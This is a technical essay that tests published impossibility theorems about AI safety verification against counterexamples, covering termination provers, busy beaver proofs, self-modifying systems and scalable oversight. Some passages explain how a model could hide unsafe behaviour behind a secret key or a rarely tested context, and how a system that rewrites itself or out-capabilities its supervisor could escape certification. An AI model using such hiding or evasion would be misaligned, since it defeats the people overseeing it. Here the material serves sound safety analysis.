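The paper takes one error in a billion as a realistic requirement and places it "squarely within this intractable region" for sufficiently complex systems. This gets the direction wrong, because 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as *m* grows and is below one in a billion from 30 bits upwards. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the requirement for larger systems. Random testing can address it, and the number of tests needed doesn't depend on *m*. If three billion random inputs produce no error, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate on such inputs is below one in a billion. This isn't a proof, and it doesn't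 rule out errors that an attacker could find by searching for bad inputs.

A separate theorem in the paper is meant to extend impossibility results from perfect safety to any positive error rate. Its proof assumes that every system that meets a loose error limit also meets a stricter one, but only the reverse is true. A system that fails at most once in a thousand cases may well fail more than once in a billion. If the theorem were true, systems within any given error limit would be so rare that random sampling would practically never find one. But in the paper's own simulation, about 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) had an error rate below 1%.

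The only argument that checking takes an exponential amount of computation is a proof sketch based on cryptography. According to the sketch, a system could use a secret key to decide when to cause a catastrophe, and detecting this would require breaking the encryption. But the system described causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so its chance of passing 20 random tests is about one in a million. A better example would be a system that causes a catastrophe only when given one secret password, because random tests would almost certainly not include the password.

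Yao also uses an unusual measure of capability: the number of input bits *m* for which an architecture can represent every possible yes-or-no function. A memory chip can do this by storing one answer for each input. The measure describes what someone could build with an architecture, including its most awkward cases, rather than what a particular trained system does.

Some evidence supports a weaker claim, that better networks can be harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues' report includes image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to an image. Making one of them wider raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of problems that a leading verifier couldn't solve within 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. With classifiers trained to withstand larger changes, the wider version was also slightly more accurate, but the share barely changed, from 1.34% to 1.32%. These networks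 are too few to establish a general law, let alone an exponential one.

### Hardness that depends on a conjecture

NP-completeness makes verification intractable only if P ≠ NP, and beliefs about what computers can't do quickly are sometimes wrong. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two hypotheses that many other hardness results had relied on. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers (3SUM) requires essentially *n*² steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP) requires essentially *n*³ steps. Their algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

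The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% less than *n*², and the overhead of a more complicated method can easily cancel that out. But any hardness result that assumed one of the hypotheses is no longer supported.

P ≠ NP could also turn out to be false. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would make the verification of ReLU networks tractable in the technical sense, though a method that took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice. No new algorithm could overturn the undecidability of the halting problem, because the proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard and applies to every possible algorithm, including those not yet discovered.

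## Third check: do the hard cases occur in practice?

The halting problem is undecidable, so every method for deciding whether programs halt fails on some program. Engineers still regularly prove that particular programs halt or never divide by zero. How much undecidability matters in practice depends on whether people write and use the programs on which the methods fail.

### Proving that a loop stops

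The usual way to prove that a loop stops is to find a ranking function, a quantity that falls in every round and can't fall forever. If a loop counts down from a whole number to 0, the number itself is a ranking function. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give a harder example, in which *x* and *y* can start as any whole numbers:

```
while x > 0:
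    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

Here *x* doesn't fall in every round. If *x* starts at 5 and *y* at −2, the values of *x* are 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2.

One solution is to use a pair of numbers. The first is 1 − *y* while *y* is at most 0, and 0 after that. The second is *x*. We compare pairs in dictionary order, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. In the example, the pairs are (3, 5), (2, 7), (1, 8), (0, 8), (0, 7), (0, 5) and (0, 2), and then the loop stops.

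The proof has two cases. If *y* is at most 0, the round lowers the first number by 1, whatever happens to *x*. If *y* is at least 1, the first number stays at 0 and *x* falls by at least 1. The first number can fall only finitely many times, and after that *x* can fall only finitely many times before it reaches 0 or less and the loop ends. The proof covers infinitely many starting values, but it assumes that numbers can be any size. Numbers on a real computer can overflow, and engineers usually check for that separately.

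If a loop always stops and makes no random choices, the number of rounds left is a ranking function. But this doesn't help anyone find a usable formula, so tools search among simple types of formula and return "unknown" if none fits. For the loop above, Li and colleagues show that no single formula of the form *ax* + *by* + *c* works.

### Accepting some false alarms

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, can prove that a program never does something. Instead of following exact values, the analyser works with descriptions that cover every value that could occur, such as intervals. Suppose a list has items numbered from 0 to 100, and we want to prove that this program never asks for an item that doesn't exist:

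```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 2
print item i of the list
```

The analyser computes a range that contains *i* at the start and after every round. The range begins as 0 to 0, then grows to 0 to 2 and 0 to 4. To avoid following the loop round by round, the analyser widens the range to "0 or more" and then narrows it. A new round begins only if *i* is at most 99, and adding 2 gives at most 101, so the narrowed range is 0 to 101. The loop ends only when *i* is at least 100, so its final value is 100 or 101.

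That conclusion is correct, but since item 101 doesn't exist, the analyser has to report a possible error. The alarm is false, because *i* is always even and ends at 100. An analyser that also tracks whether numbers are odd or even would rule out 101 and prove the program correct. But by Rice's theorem, any analyser that always finishes and never misses an error must raise a false alarm on some program, however many such refinements it includes.

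Engineers need to eliminate false alarms only on their own programs. Astrée's developers report that in November 2003 the analyser, which is based on abstract interpretation, proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software contains no runtime errors such as division by zero. The software has 132,000 lines of C code, and the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC. This was possible partly because the developers tailored Astrée to one family of control programs, which don't request new memory while running or contain functions that call themselves.

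### What a full proof costs

A program without runtime errors may still not do its job. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that the 8,700 lines of C in an operating system's core, or kernel, behave as a mathematical specification requires. A computer checked all of the proof's roughly 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, whereas the proof took about 20, including 9 for tools that other projects could reuse. The team designed the kernel with the proof in mind, and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of low-level code were correct.

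Tests of compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, have provided independent evidence on whether such proofs are worth the effort. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to 11 compilers and found bugs in all of them. Xavier Leroy and colleagues had formally verified most of one of these compilers, CompCert, and the bugs found in it were all in parts that the proof didn't cover.

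### Automatic provers and language models

Airbus and the seL4 team knew in advance which program they wanted to verify, whereas competitions test tools on programs that somebody else has chosen. The largest competition, SV-COMP, tested 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs in 2026 (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*).

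In one SV-COMP category, tools must decide whether a program always stops. A tool gains 2 points for correctly answering that a program stops, but loses 32 if it gives that answer for a program that can run forever (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). An answer of "unknown" scores 0. The winner, PROTON, scored 3,368 out of a possible 3,734 points on 2,146 programs, and the runner-up, UAutomizer, scored 2,616 (SV-COMP, 2026).

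These scores depend strongly on the type of program. On a separate set of 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers (software that lets an operating system control hardware), UAutomizer scored 201 out of 257 points and PROTON scored 37.

Sultan and colleagues gave the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition to language models from that year. They collected several answers to each task and counted an answer only if ten out of ten agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them in second and third place behind PROTON.

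These answers were mostly predictions without proof. The models got full marks for correctly answering that a program stops, without giving a reason. If they answered that a program could run forever, they had to describe an endless run in a form that another tool could check. Only about 41% of the two models' correct "could run forever" answers came with a valid description. The models are useful for finding likely bugs, but a developer who needs a guarantee can't rely on their answer that a program stops.

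Li and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model propose a ranking function, which a conventional verifier checks. If the check fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again. The system also checks that the model hasn't changed the program to make the proof easier. The system proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs that stop (93%), and for 346 when combined with PROTON. The model's mistakes can't cause a wrong verdict as long as the verifier works correctly.

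### Tiny programs that nobody can settle

Provers can fail on short programs that weren't written to defeat them. The mathematician Tibor Radó devised a game in 1962 that produces very short ones. It uses all Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols, each started on a blank tape. Some stop and others run forever. The busy beaver number S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping.

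If we know S(*n*), we can tell whether a given *n*-state machine stops by running it for S(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. This means no algorithm can compute S(*n*) for every *n*, but people can still prove individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum.

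*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that a five-state machine that halts, started on a blank tape, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps. There are almost 17 trillion five-state machines, but only 181,385,789 remain after removing duplicates and ignoring instructions that a machine never reaches. An online collaboration, most of whose members have no academic affiliation, wrote programs called deciders that each settle a large family of machines. Almost all the deciders use abstract interpretation to show that a machine never halts. They look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that no step can leave, and that contains no halting configuration.

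A five-state machine is completely described by a table with ten entries, yet all the deciders failed on thirteen of these machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen eventually repeats itself, but only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The computer-checked proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

Nobody knows S(6). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine, discovered in June 2025, that stops after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps. In this notation, 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, and 10↑↑4 means 10 to the power of that. On 30 October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines were still undecided, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. Blanchard and colleagues put the number of machines to examine at about 33 billion, so roughly one in 25 million remains undecided. The number is falling quickly. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a research digest, records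 a drop from 964 to 797 that month, counting equivalent machines once, and credits much of the progress to AI.

One of the remaining machines, Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number *x* with 3*x*/2 and an odd one with (3*x* − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine stops if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers are about as unpredictable as coin tosses, the chance that it ever stops is less than one in 10^224,000,000. Almost everyone who has studied the machine expects it to run forever, but nobody has proved it. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem in number theory.

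With 25 states, a machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stop if and only if one exists. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon that 230 states are enough for a machine that stops if and only if ZFC, the standard set theory, contains a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but standard mathematics can't prove that it does, because by another theorem of Gödel's a consistent ZFC can't prove its own consistency. Incompleteness guarantees that such programs exist, and this one would fit on a few pages.

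### Halting for almost all programs

For one kind of Turing machine, the halting problem is easy for all but a negligible share of programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves this by giving a fast algorithm that correctly decides whether a machine halts for a share of all *n*-state machines that approaches 100% as *n* grows.

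Disappointingly, the algorithm settles most machines because they break down early. The tape in the model has a left end, where the machine starts, and the run breaks off if the machine tries to move past it. Whenever a randomly chosen machine enters a state for the first time, it is equally likely to move left or right. A machine with many states usually visits a lot of them before it returns to one, and during this random walk it almost certainly steps off the tape, so the algorithm mainly has to watch for this. The argument doesn't work on a tape that is endless in both directions, as in the busy beaver game, because there is no edge to step off.

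The result is false for languages in which programmers can add any text after the end of a program. For any candidate halting decider, we can add arbitrary text to the end of its version of `contrary`. The resulting program still runs the candidate on its own full text and then does the opposite of what the candidate predicts, so the candidate fails on every variant. If `contrary` is 1,000 bits long, the variants make up at least one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of all texts of any greater length. This share is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as programs get longer, so the candidate's success rate can't approach 100%.

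Both arguments give every possible program equal weight. Developers don't choose programs at random, so we can't use either argument to estimate how often they will encounter a hard case. Results from competitions and projects such as seL4 are better evidence.

### Finding a proof and checking one

How long it takes to check a formal proof depends mainly on the proof's length, but nobody can calculate in general how long it might take to find one. If an algorithm could compute an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement, we could decide whether a statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. But no algorithm can decide provability in a consistent theory strong enough to describe computations, so no algorithm can compute that limit.

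This doesn't prevent people or machines from finding particular proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct on 21 November after several independent checks. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized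 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof also answers a halting question. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so we now know that it runs forever.

People still have to read the statement the computer checked, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless. This can be a small job. The five-state busy beaver proof has more than 27,000 lines, but the main theorem and the definitions it depends on fit into a file of 121 lines. Using a second proof checker reduces the remaining risk, which is a fault in the first. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the busy beaver proof from its original language, Coq, into Lean, and the translation was complete by 25 July.

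### The programme for provably safe AI

If proofs are easy to check, we don't have to trust whoever finds them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a safety strategy on this in *Provably Safe Systems*. A powerful AI would write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and people would run the program only if a simple checker accepted the proof. The assistant that runs only certified scripts uses the same approach on a much smaller scale.

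Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out three components that such a guarantee requires:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't

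For the office assistant, the world model could describe a file system and the commands that change it, and the specification could state that no file outside a certain folder ever disappears. Engineers know how to write both. For an AI that designs medicines, the world model would have to predict what a new molecule does in the human body, and the specification would have to define harm.

Critics of formal verification see its reliance on models as the main difficulty. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof holds only for a model, that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model accurately, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. The objection applies even to ordinary computers. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows.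 A proof about a program doesn't cover this effect if its model assumes that memory keeps what the program stored.

Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't need to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for models that represent their own uncertainty. If nobody knows whether a component will fail, the model can include both possibilities, and the proof has to cover both. This works well when people know what could go wrong but not how likely it is. It doesn't protect against possibilities nobody thought to include, and a model that allowed for almost anything would rule out almost every useful action.

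The critics' case doesn't depend on undecidability. Even if we could answer every question about every program, we still wouldn't know whether the world model was accurate or whether the specification described what people mean by harm. The halting problem is therefore a weaker objection to provably safe AI than the one these critics make.

### Code that comes without reasons

The success of software verification may also be a poor guide to neural networks. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it will stop, and a ranking function is a precise version of that reason. The seL4 team knew what each part of the kernel was for, so they could state the invariants the proof needed. But training produces only the network's weights, with no explanation of why the network should behave well on inputs outside the training examples. Anyone trying to prove that it does has to find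 the reason afterwards, and there may not be one.

The busy beaver machines are a closer comparison, since nobody designed those for a purpose either. General methods could determine whether a machine halts for all but 13 of the 181 million five-state machines, which suggests that most undesigned programs can be analysed. But each of the 13 exceptions needed its own proof despite having only ten table entries, and a large network has billions of weights. The comparison is inexact because a network with a fixed number of layers always stops and training selects for good performance, whereas the busy beaver project had to deal with every machine.

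There is no evidence that training tends to produce networks whose safety depends on something like Antihydra. That removes one reason for pessimism, but it doesn't prove that any network is safe, and network verifiers already fail on many ordinary trained networks.

This reverses the order of difficulty among the assistants. The single-answer network is finite, so questions about its behaviour are decidable, but its weights come with no reasons a verifier could use. The halting problem applies most directly to the agent that writes and runs its own code, but that agent's scripts are ordinary software. Its developers can require it to supply a ranking function or an invariant with each script, and Li and colleagues show that language models can often do this for short programs.

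## Fourth check: does the conclusion follow from the proof?

The first three checks concern which systems a theorem covers and how often its hard cases arise. Authors can also draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from their theorem. This error is easy to miss because the proof itself may be correct. Three impossibility papers from 2026 each contain it, and in each case an example small enough to check by hand shows it.

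### Complex cases and proofs of complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) represents a single AI decision as a string *x* that records the input, the output and the policy the output must follow. For a self-driving car, these might be the traffic, a braking command and a minimum stopping distance. To certify the decision, a verifier has to prove "*x* complies" in a fixed formal theory. The theory must be sound, and a computer must be able to list its proofs.

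Hasan first shows that complex compliant strings exist. The paper assumes that, at infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed share of strings, such as one in eight, comply. Fewer than one in eight strings have a complexity more than three bits below their length, so at least one compliant string at each of these lengths is almost incompressible.

The proof of the main theorem then adapts Chaitin's argument. If the theory proved "*x* complies and K(*x*) is greater than *n*" for some string *x* and a very large *n*, a program much shorter than *n* bits could search for that proof and print *x*. K(*x*) would then be less than *n*, contradicting the proof. So the theory proves no statement of this form when *n* is large.

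This is correct. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, however much computing power it has.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. A theory that proves two claims jointly can also prove each one separately. By Chaitin's theorem, the theory can't prove "K(*x*) is greater than *n*" for large *n*, so it can't prove "*x* complies and K(*x*) is greater than *n*" either. The proof would work equally well if "*x* equals *x*" replaced "*x* complies". But a verifier only has to prove that *x* complies, not that *x* is complex.

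The policy "the last bit is 0" is a counterexample to Hasan's conclusion. Half of all strings comply with it, so Hasan's assumption holds. One compliant string is a record of a million coin tosses followed by a 0. By Shen's estimate, no one can prove in standard mathematics that this string has a complexity above 100,000, but anyone can prove that it complies by reading its last bit. The same proof works for every other compliant string, however complex.

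The claim is also false for any other policy that a program can check case by case, because the record of a successful check is a proof. For example, if a car needs 25 metres to stop and the nearest obstacle is 30 metres away, it can stop in time. Thousands of irregular leaves in the camera image make the string more complex, but they don't affect this comparison.

The conclusion can be true if no program can check the policy. Suppose the output is a script, and the policy forbids scripts that ever delete everything. Any sound theory then fails to certify infinitely many safe scripts. Whatever complexity limit we choose, some of these scripts exceed it, because only finitely many strings lie below it. But this follows from the halting problem, and the theory may also fail to certify quite simple scripts.

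Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, so that a checker only has to verify the proof. This idea, which underlies proof-carrying code, is a good one, but it conflicts with the paper's conclusion. Hasan defines certification as the existence of a proof that the checker accepts, so a complex case that nobody could certify would have no proof to attach.

Chaitin made the same mistake in 1974, when he suggested that axioms containing less than *t* bits of information can't prove theorems containing *t* bits. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, recounts how critics refuted this. Fallis pointed out in 1996 that a sound formal system proves infinitely many theorems, but only finitely many statements are less complex than the system. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, give the simple example of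 arithmetic, which proves every statement of the form "*n* + 1 = 1 + *n*", although the complexity of these statements grows without limit as *n* does.

Salehi reports that Chaitin corrected the principle in 1992. In the new version, axioms of complexity N can't prove a statement which "asserts that a specific object" is much more complex than N. Chaitin explained that leaving out the quoted words had produced the oversimplified version. Hasan's conclusion also omits them.

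Calude and Jürgensen tried to repair the original principle by measuring a statement's complexity minus its length. Salehi shows that this fails too, and gives a short argument that covers many other measures. A contradiction proves every statement. If no statement could prove another with a higher value, then no statement could have a higher value than a contradiction. So the principle must fail for any measure that has no upper limit, including Kolmogorov complexity.

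### A verifier that never reads the threshold

Agarwal argues from two theorems that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. The first, the "semantic barrier", is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. This follows from NP-hardness for ReLU networks, if P ≠ NP, and from Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems. Agarwal acknowledges that only the NP-hardness result applies to deployed language models. The second, the "statistical barrier", is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete.

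The paper illustrates both with the toy system that outputs 1 for numbers above its threshold and 0 otherwise. Its inputs range from 0 to 1, and its alignment score is the share of inputs for which it outputs 1. A threshold of 0.04 gives a score of 96%, and 0.06 gives 94%. The required score is 95%, so the threshold can be at most 0.05.

The proof of the statistical barrier has three steps:

1. A tractable verifier has time for only a limited number of tests. Nine tests, for example, divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten gaps, at least one of which is 0.1 or more wide.
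2. Two systems with thresholds in the same gap give the same outputs in all nine tests, so the verifier must return the same verdict on both.
3. If the permitted limit lies between the two thresholds, one system is aligned and the other isn't. A verifier that approves both is unsound, and one that rejects both is incomplete.

The error is in the second step. Systems with identical outputs must get identical verdicts only if the verifier has access to nothing but outputs. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and measures the verifier's running time against the size of the system's parameters. Such a verifier can read the threshold and compare it with 0.05. This comparison gives the right verdict on every system in the family, so the verifier is sound, complete and tractable, which makes the example a counterexample to the theorem it was supposed to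 illustrate.

A tester who can't read the threshold can still run the system on an input of 0.05. The system with threshold 0.04 outputs 1 and the system with threshold 0.06 outputs 0. Approving only systems that output 1 gives the right verdict for every threshold except exactly 0.05, which is permitted but fails the test. Agarwal calculates that a sound verifier with nine tests must wrongly reject a range of thresholds at least 0.05 wide. But he sets the limit only after the verifier has chosen its tests, whereas a real tester would normally know the limit and test close to it.

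Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A verifier, which calculates bounds from the weights, certified regions covering up to 49% of the square. It returned "inconclusive" for regions covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the statistical barrier predicts.

The experiment is better evidence against the barrier than for it. The verifier certified infinitely many inputs in one fast calculation, without testing any of them. Its failure on larger regions shows only that its bounds were too loose. The 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear within each piece, so an exact check of the whole square would be quick. That check might find violations, since the trained network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

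#### Whether reading the code helps

Agarwal claims that the two barriers are independent, so the statistical one would remain even if P = NP. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) studies a case that contradicts this. A logic circuit takes *n* bits as input, and we want to know if it ever outputs 1. A tester who sees only outputs needs about 2ⁿ tests in the worst case. For an analyst who has the circuit diagram, the problem is NP-complete, and nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. If P = NP, the analyst has a fast method but the tester still needs about 2ⁿ tests, so the statistical barrier would stop only the tester.

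Whether code helps in general is an open question. The Black-Box Hypothesis, which Boaz Barak and colleagues proposed in 2001, states that if an efficient analyst can use a circuit's diagram to determine a property of what the circuit computes, then an efficient tester can determine it from the outputs and a limit on the circuit's size. Barak and colleagues showed that one variant is false if one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that proving the main hypothesis would also prove P ≠ NP. Agarwal's second step therefore assumes something very similar to a hypothesis that nobody knows how to prove.

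Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when there is a reasonably efficient way to find out whether a circuit ever outputs 1. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) proves a result of this kind for nondeterministic circuits, which are allowed to guess. For these circuits, the limits of testing hold exactly when analysis is difficult, so the two are not independent.

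#### What remains of the result

The semantic barrier alone implies that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for all ReLU networks, so that claim still holds. The claim assumes P ≠ NP and concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether a verifier can handle the networks people use.

The statistical barrier still holds as a limit on black-box testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) develops this limit for models that behave differently in a context that tests rarely include. If the context comes up once in a million test prompts, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, though it might be common in actual use. The paper proves that testers cannot reduce their error below a certain minimum in such cases, even if they choose each test based on earlier results. A model could also hide its unsafe behaviour behind a cryptographic key,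 so that no efficient tester without the key could tell it from a safe one. In the paper's setting, an analyst who probes the model's internals can avoid these limits.

Agarwal's practical advice is also sound. A safety claim should specify which of the three demands it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what falls outside it. One example is OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its own test prompts, and Agarwal notes that the figure puts no limit on what the model does with other prompts.

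### Statements about every finite structure

The second check relies on the argument that real computers are finite, so questions about them are decidable. Gumbau Mezquita tries to rebut this argument using a theorem that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as ten people and a list of who is taller than whom. The theorem concerns statements in first-order logic, which describe objects and relations with words like "every", "some", "and" and "not". We can check such a statement in any one finite structure by going through the objects. Some statements are true in every finite structure that has at least one object, such as "if nobody is taller than themselves, and A is taller than C whenever A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then there is someone with nobody taller than them". If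 we replace people with whole numbers and "taller" with "greater", the statement is false, because there is no largest whole number.

Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a statement that describes a complete record of a run of P that stops, as a table with one row per step. The statement requires the first row to show P's starting state, each later row to follow from the previous one by P's rules, and some row to show that P has stopped.

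If P stops, its record is a finite structure in which the statement "this is a record of P stopping" is true. If P runs forever, there is no such structure. The statement's negation is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if P runs forever, so an algorithm that decided which statements are true in every finite structure would decide halting. No method can even confirm all such statements, because it could then confirm that a program runs forever whenever it does, and no method can do that.

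The proof needs structures of every finite size, since a run that stops can take any number of steps. If we set a maximum size, only finitely many different structures remain, and a computer could in principle check them all. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore places no limit on checking one machine of known size. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide safety for any fixed finite structure.

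For a fixed structure, Gumbau Mezquita instead argues that verification is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains all of NP. Gumbau Mezquita says that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no verification method faster than exponential. But, as with Yao's theorem, that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, not every method faster than exponential.

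Gumbau Mezquita replies that a general AI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn itself into. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement, and people can still prove particular ones. The statement about height has a short proof. If you start with anyone and keep moving to someone taller, you can never return to the same person, so in a finite group you have to stop. Similarly, the proof that an output filter replaces the command "delete all files" doesn't depend on how much memory the computer has.

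### Systems that rewrite themselves

The paper's argument about change is a bigger problem for developers. A proof about a network with fixed weights covers only those weights. If a system can rewrite its own program, people also need to know whether the next version will be safe.

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule that takes any program and returns the next version. What the next version computes must depend only on what the current one computes, not on how its code is written. "The next version will be safe if and only if this one is" is therefore a semantic property. The paper considers rules that preserve the safety status of some programs but make at least one safe program unsafe. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether such a rule preserves its safety status. The argument is correct up to this point.

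The paper then concludes, as a corollary, that even if we know a system is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be safe too. This is a different claim, and the paper's own example contradicts it. The safety property in the example is that the program answers every input. The rule keeps only the program's answer to input 0, so any program with the property loses it at the next step. An algorithm that always returns "the next version will be unsafe" is therefore right about every system known to be safe. The difficulty in this example is deciding whether the current version is safe, which the corollary takes as given.

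Another example does support the corollary. Suppose a program does nothing except write the text of its successor, which then replaces it. The program itself deletes no files, so it is safe. But the successor can be any program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever delete everything. The same problem arises for the agent that writes and runs its own code, if it may replace itself with anything it writes.

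Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The filtered assistant is a counterexample. Suppose it can retrain its network and rewrite all its code except the filter, but can act only through the filter. Its behaviour may keep changing forever, but no version will issue the forbidden command. Developers could also use a fixed checker that accepts a new version only with a proof of safety. The checker would reject some safe improvements, but the system could still change without limit. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply if developers restrict the permitted changes enough, but regards this as sacrificing some capacity for self-improvement.

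A gate that estimates whether a change is safe has a harder task than one that demands a proof. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies classifiers that accept or block modifications when safe and unsafe ones can look alike. To keep the total risk finite over an endless series of modifications, the classifier has to keep getting stricter. Scrivens proves that if the permitted risk falls at the rates the paper considers most relevant, the classifier's acceptance rates for good changes add up to a finite total. If one good change were available at each step, the classifier would accept only a limited number on average, however long the system ran. This limit applies to classifiers, so it doesn't rule out a gate that checks proofs.

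Despite the faulty corollary, the argument about change is the strongest part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper. A certificate for one version doesn't automatically cover the next, and if developers allow every possible change, no general method can tell them which changes are safe. The paper also points out, without relying on undecidability, that checking takes time, so a new version that starts work immediately will act without a certificate until the check is finished. Developers can avoid this by delaying the new version until then.

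### Does a supervisor have to be as capable?

Some researchers hope that AI systems can help supervise other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. In one proposal, two AIs debate a question in front of a less capable judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such arrangement can certify a general AI. A supervisor weaker than the system would see only part of its behaviour, so the system could misbehave unseen. A supervisor able to represent everything the system might do would have to be Turing-complete. Gumbau Mezquita counts such a supervisor as a general AI, which would need its own supervisor, and so on endlessly.

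Being Turing-complete is very different from being generally intelligent. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language is Turing-complete, given enough memory, but has no intelligence. The theorem about the endless chain also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, so it doesn't apply to a supervisor whose program stays fixed. The paper gives no reason why a supervisor would have to rewrite itself.

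In the claim about weak supervisors, Gumbau Mezquita also assumes, without stating it, that every verifier that finishes works by testing a fixed schedule of inputs. Agarwal makes the same mistake. A verifier can also use proofs, and a proof that a countdown always reaches zero covers infinitely many starting numbers without testing any of them. Gumbau Mezquita correctly proves that, for any fixed schedule, there is a series of systems that pass every scheduled test and misbehave on every other input. But even a black-box tester could catch these systems almost immediately by choosing a few inputs at random, because they fail on everything outside the schedule.

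A simple supervisor can also enforce a particular rule on a much more capable system. The output filter needs only a text comparison to block the deletion command. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm a proof that it couldn't have found itself.

The premise is more plausible when nobody can write down a precise rule. A supervisor that has to judge whether a business plan would harm people needs a broad understanding of the world, and it may be as hard to trust as the system it supervises. That is a serious practical problem, but it arises because harm is hard to define and recognise, and undecidability adds little to it.

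### How to spot such gaps

A reader can often find gaps like these without following every line of a proof:

- Replace the safety property with something trivial, such as "*x* equals *x*". If the proof still works, its result isn't about safety.
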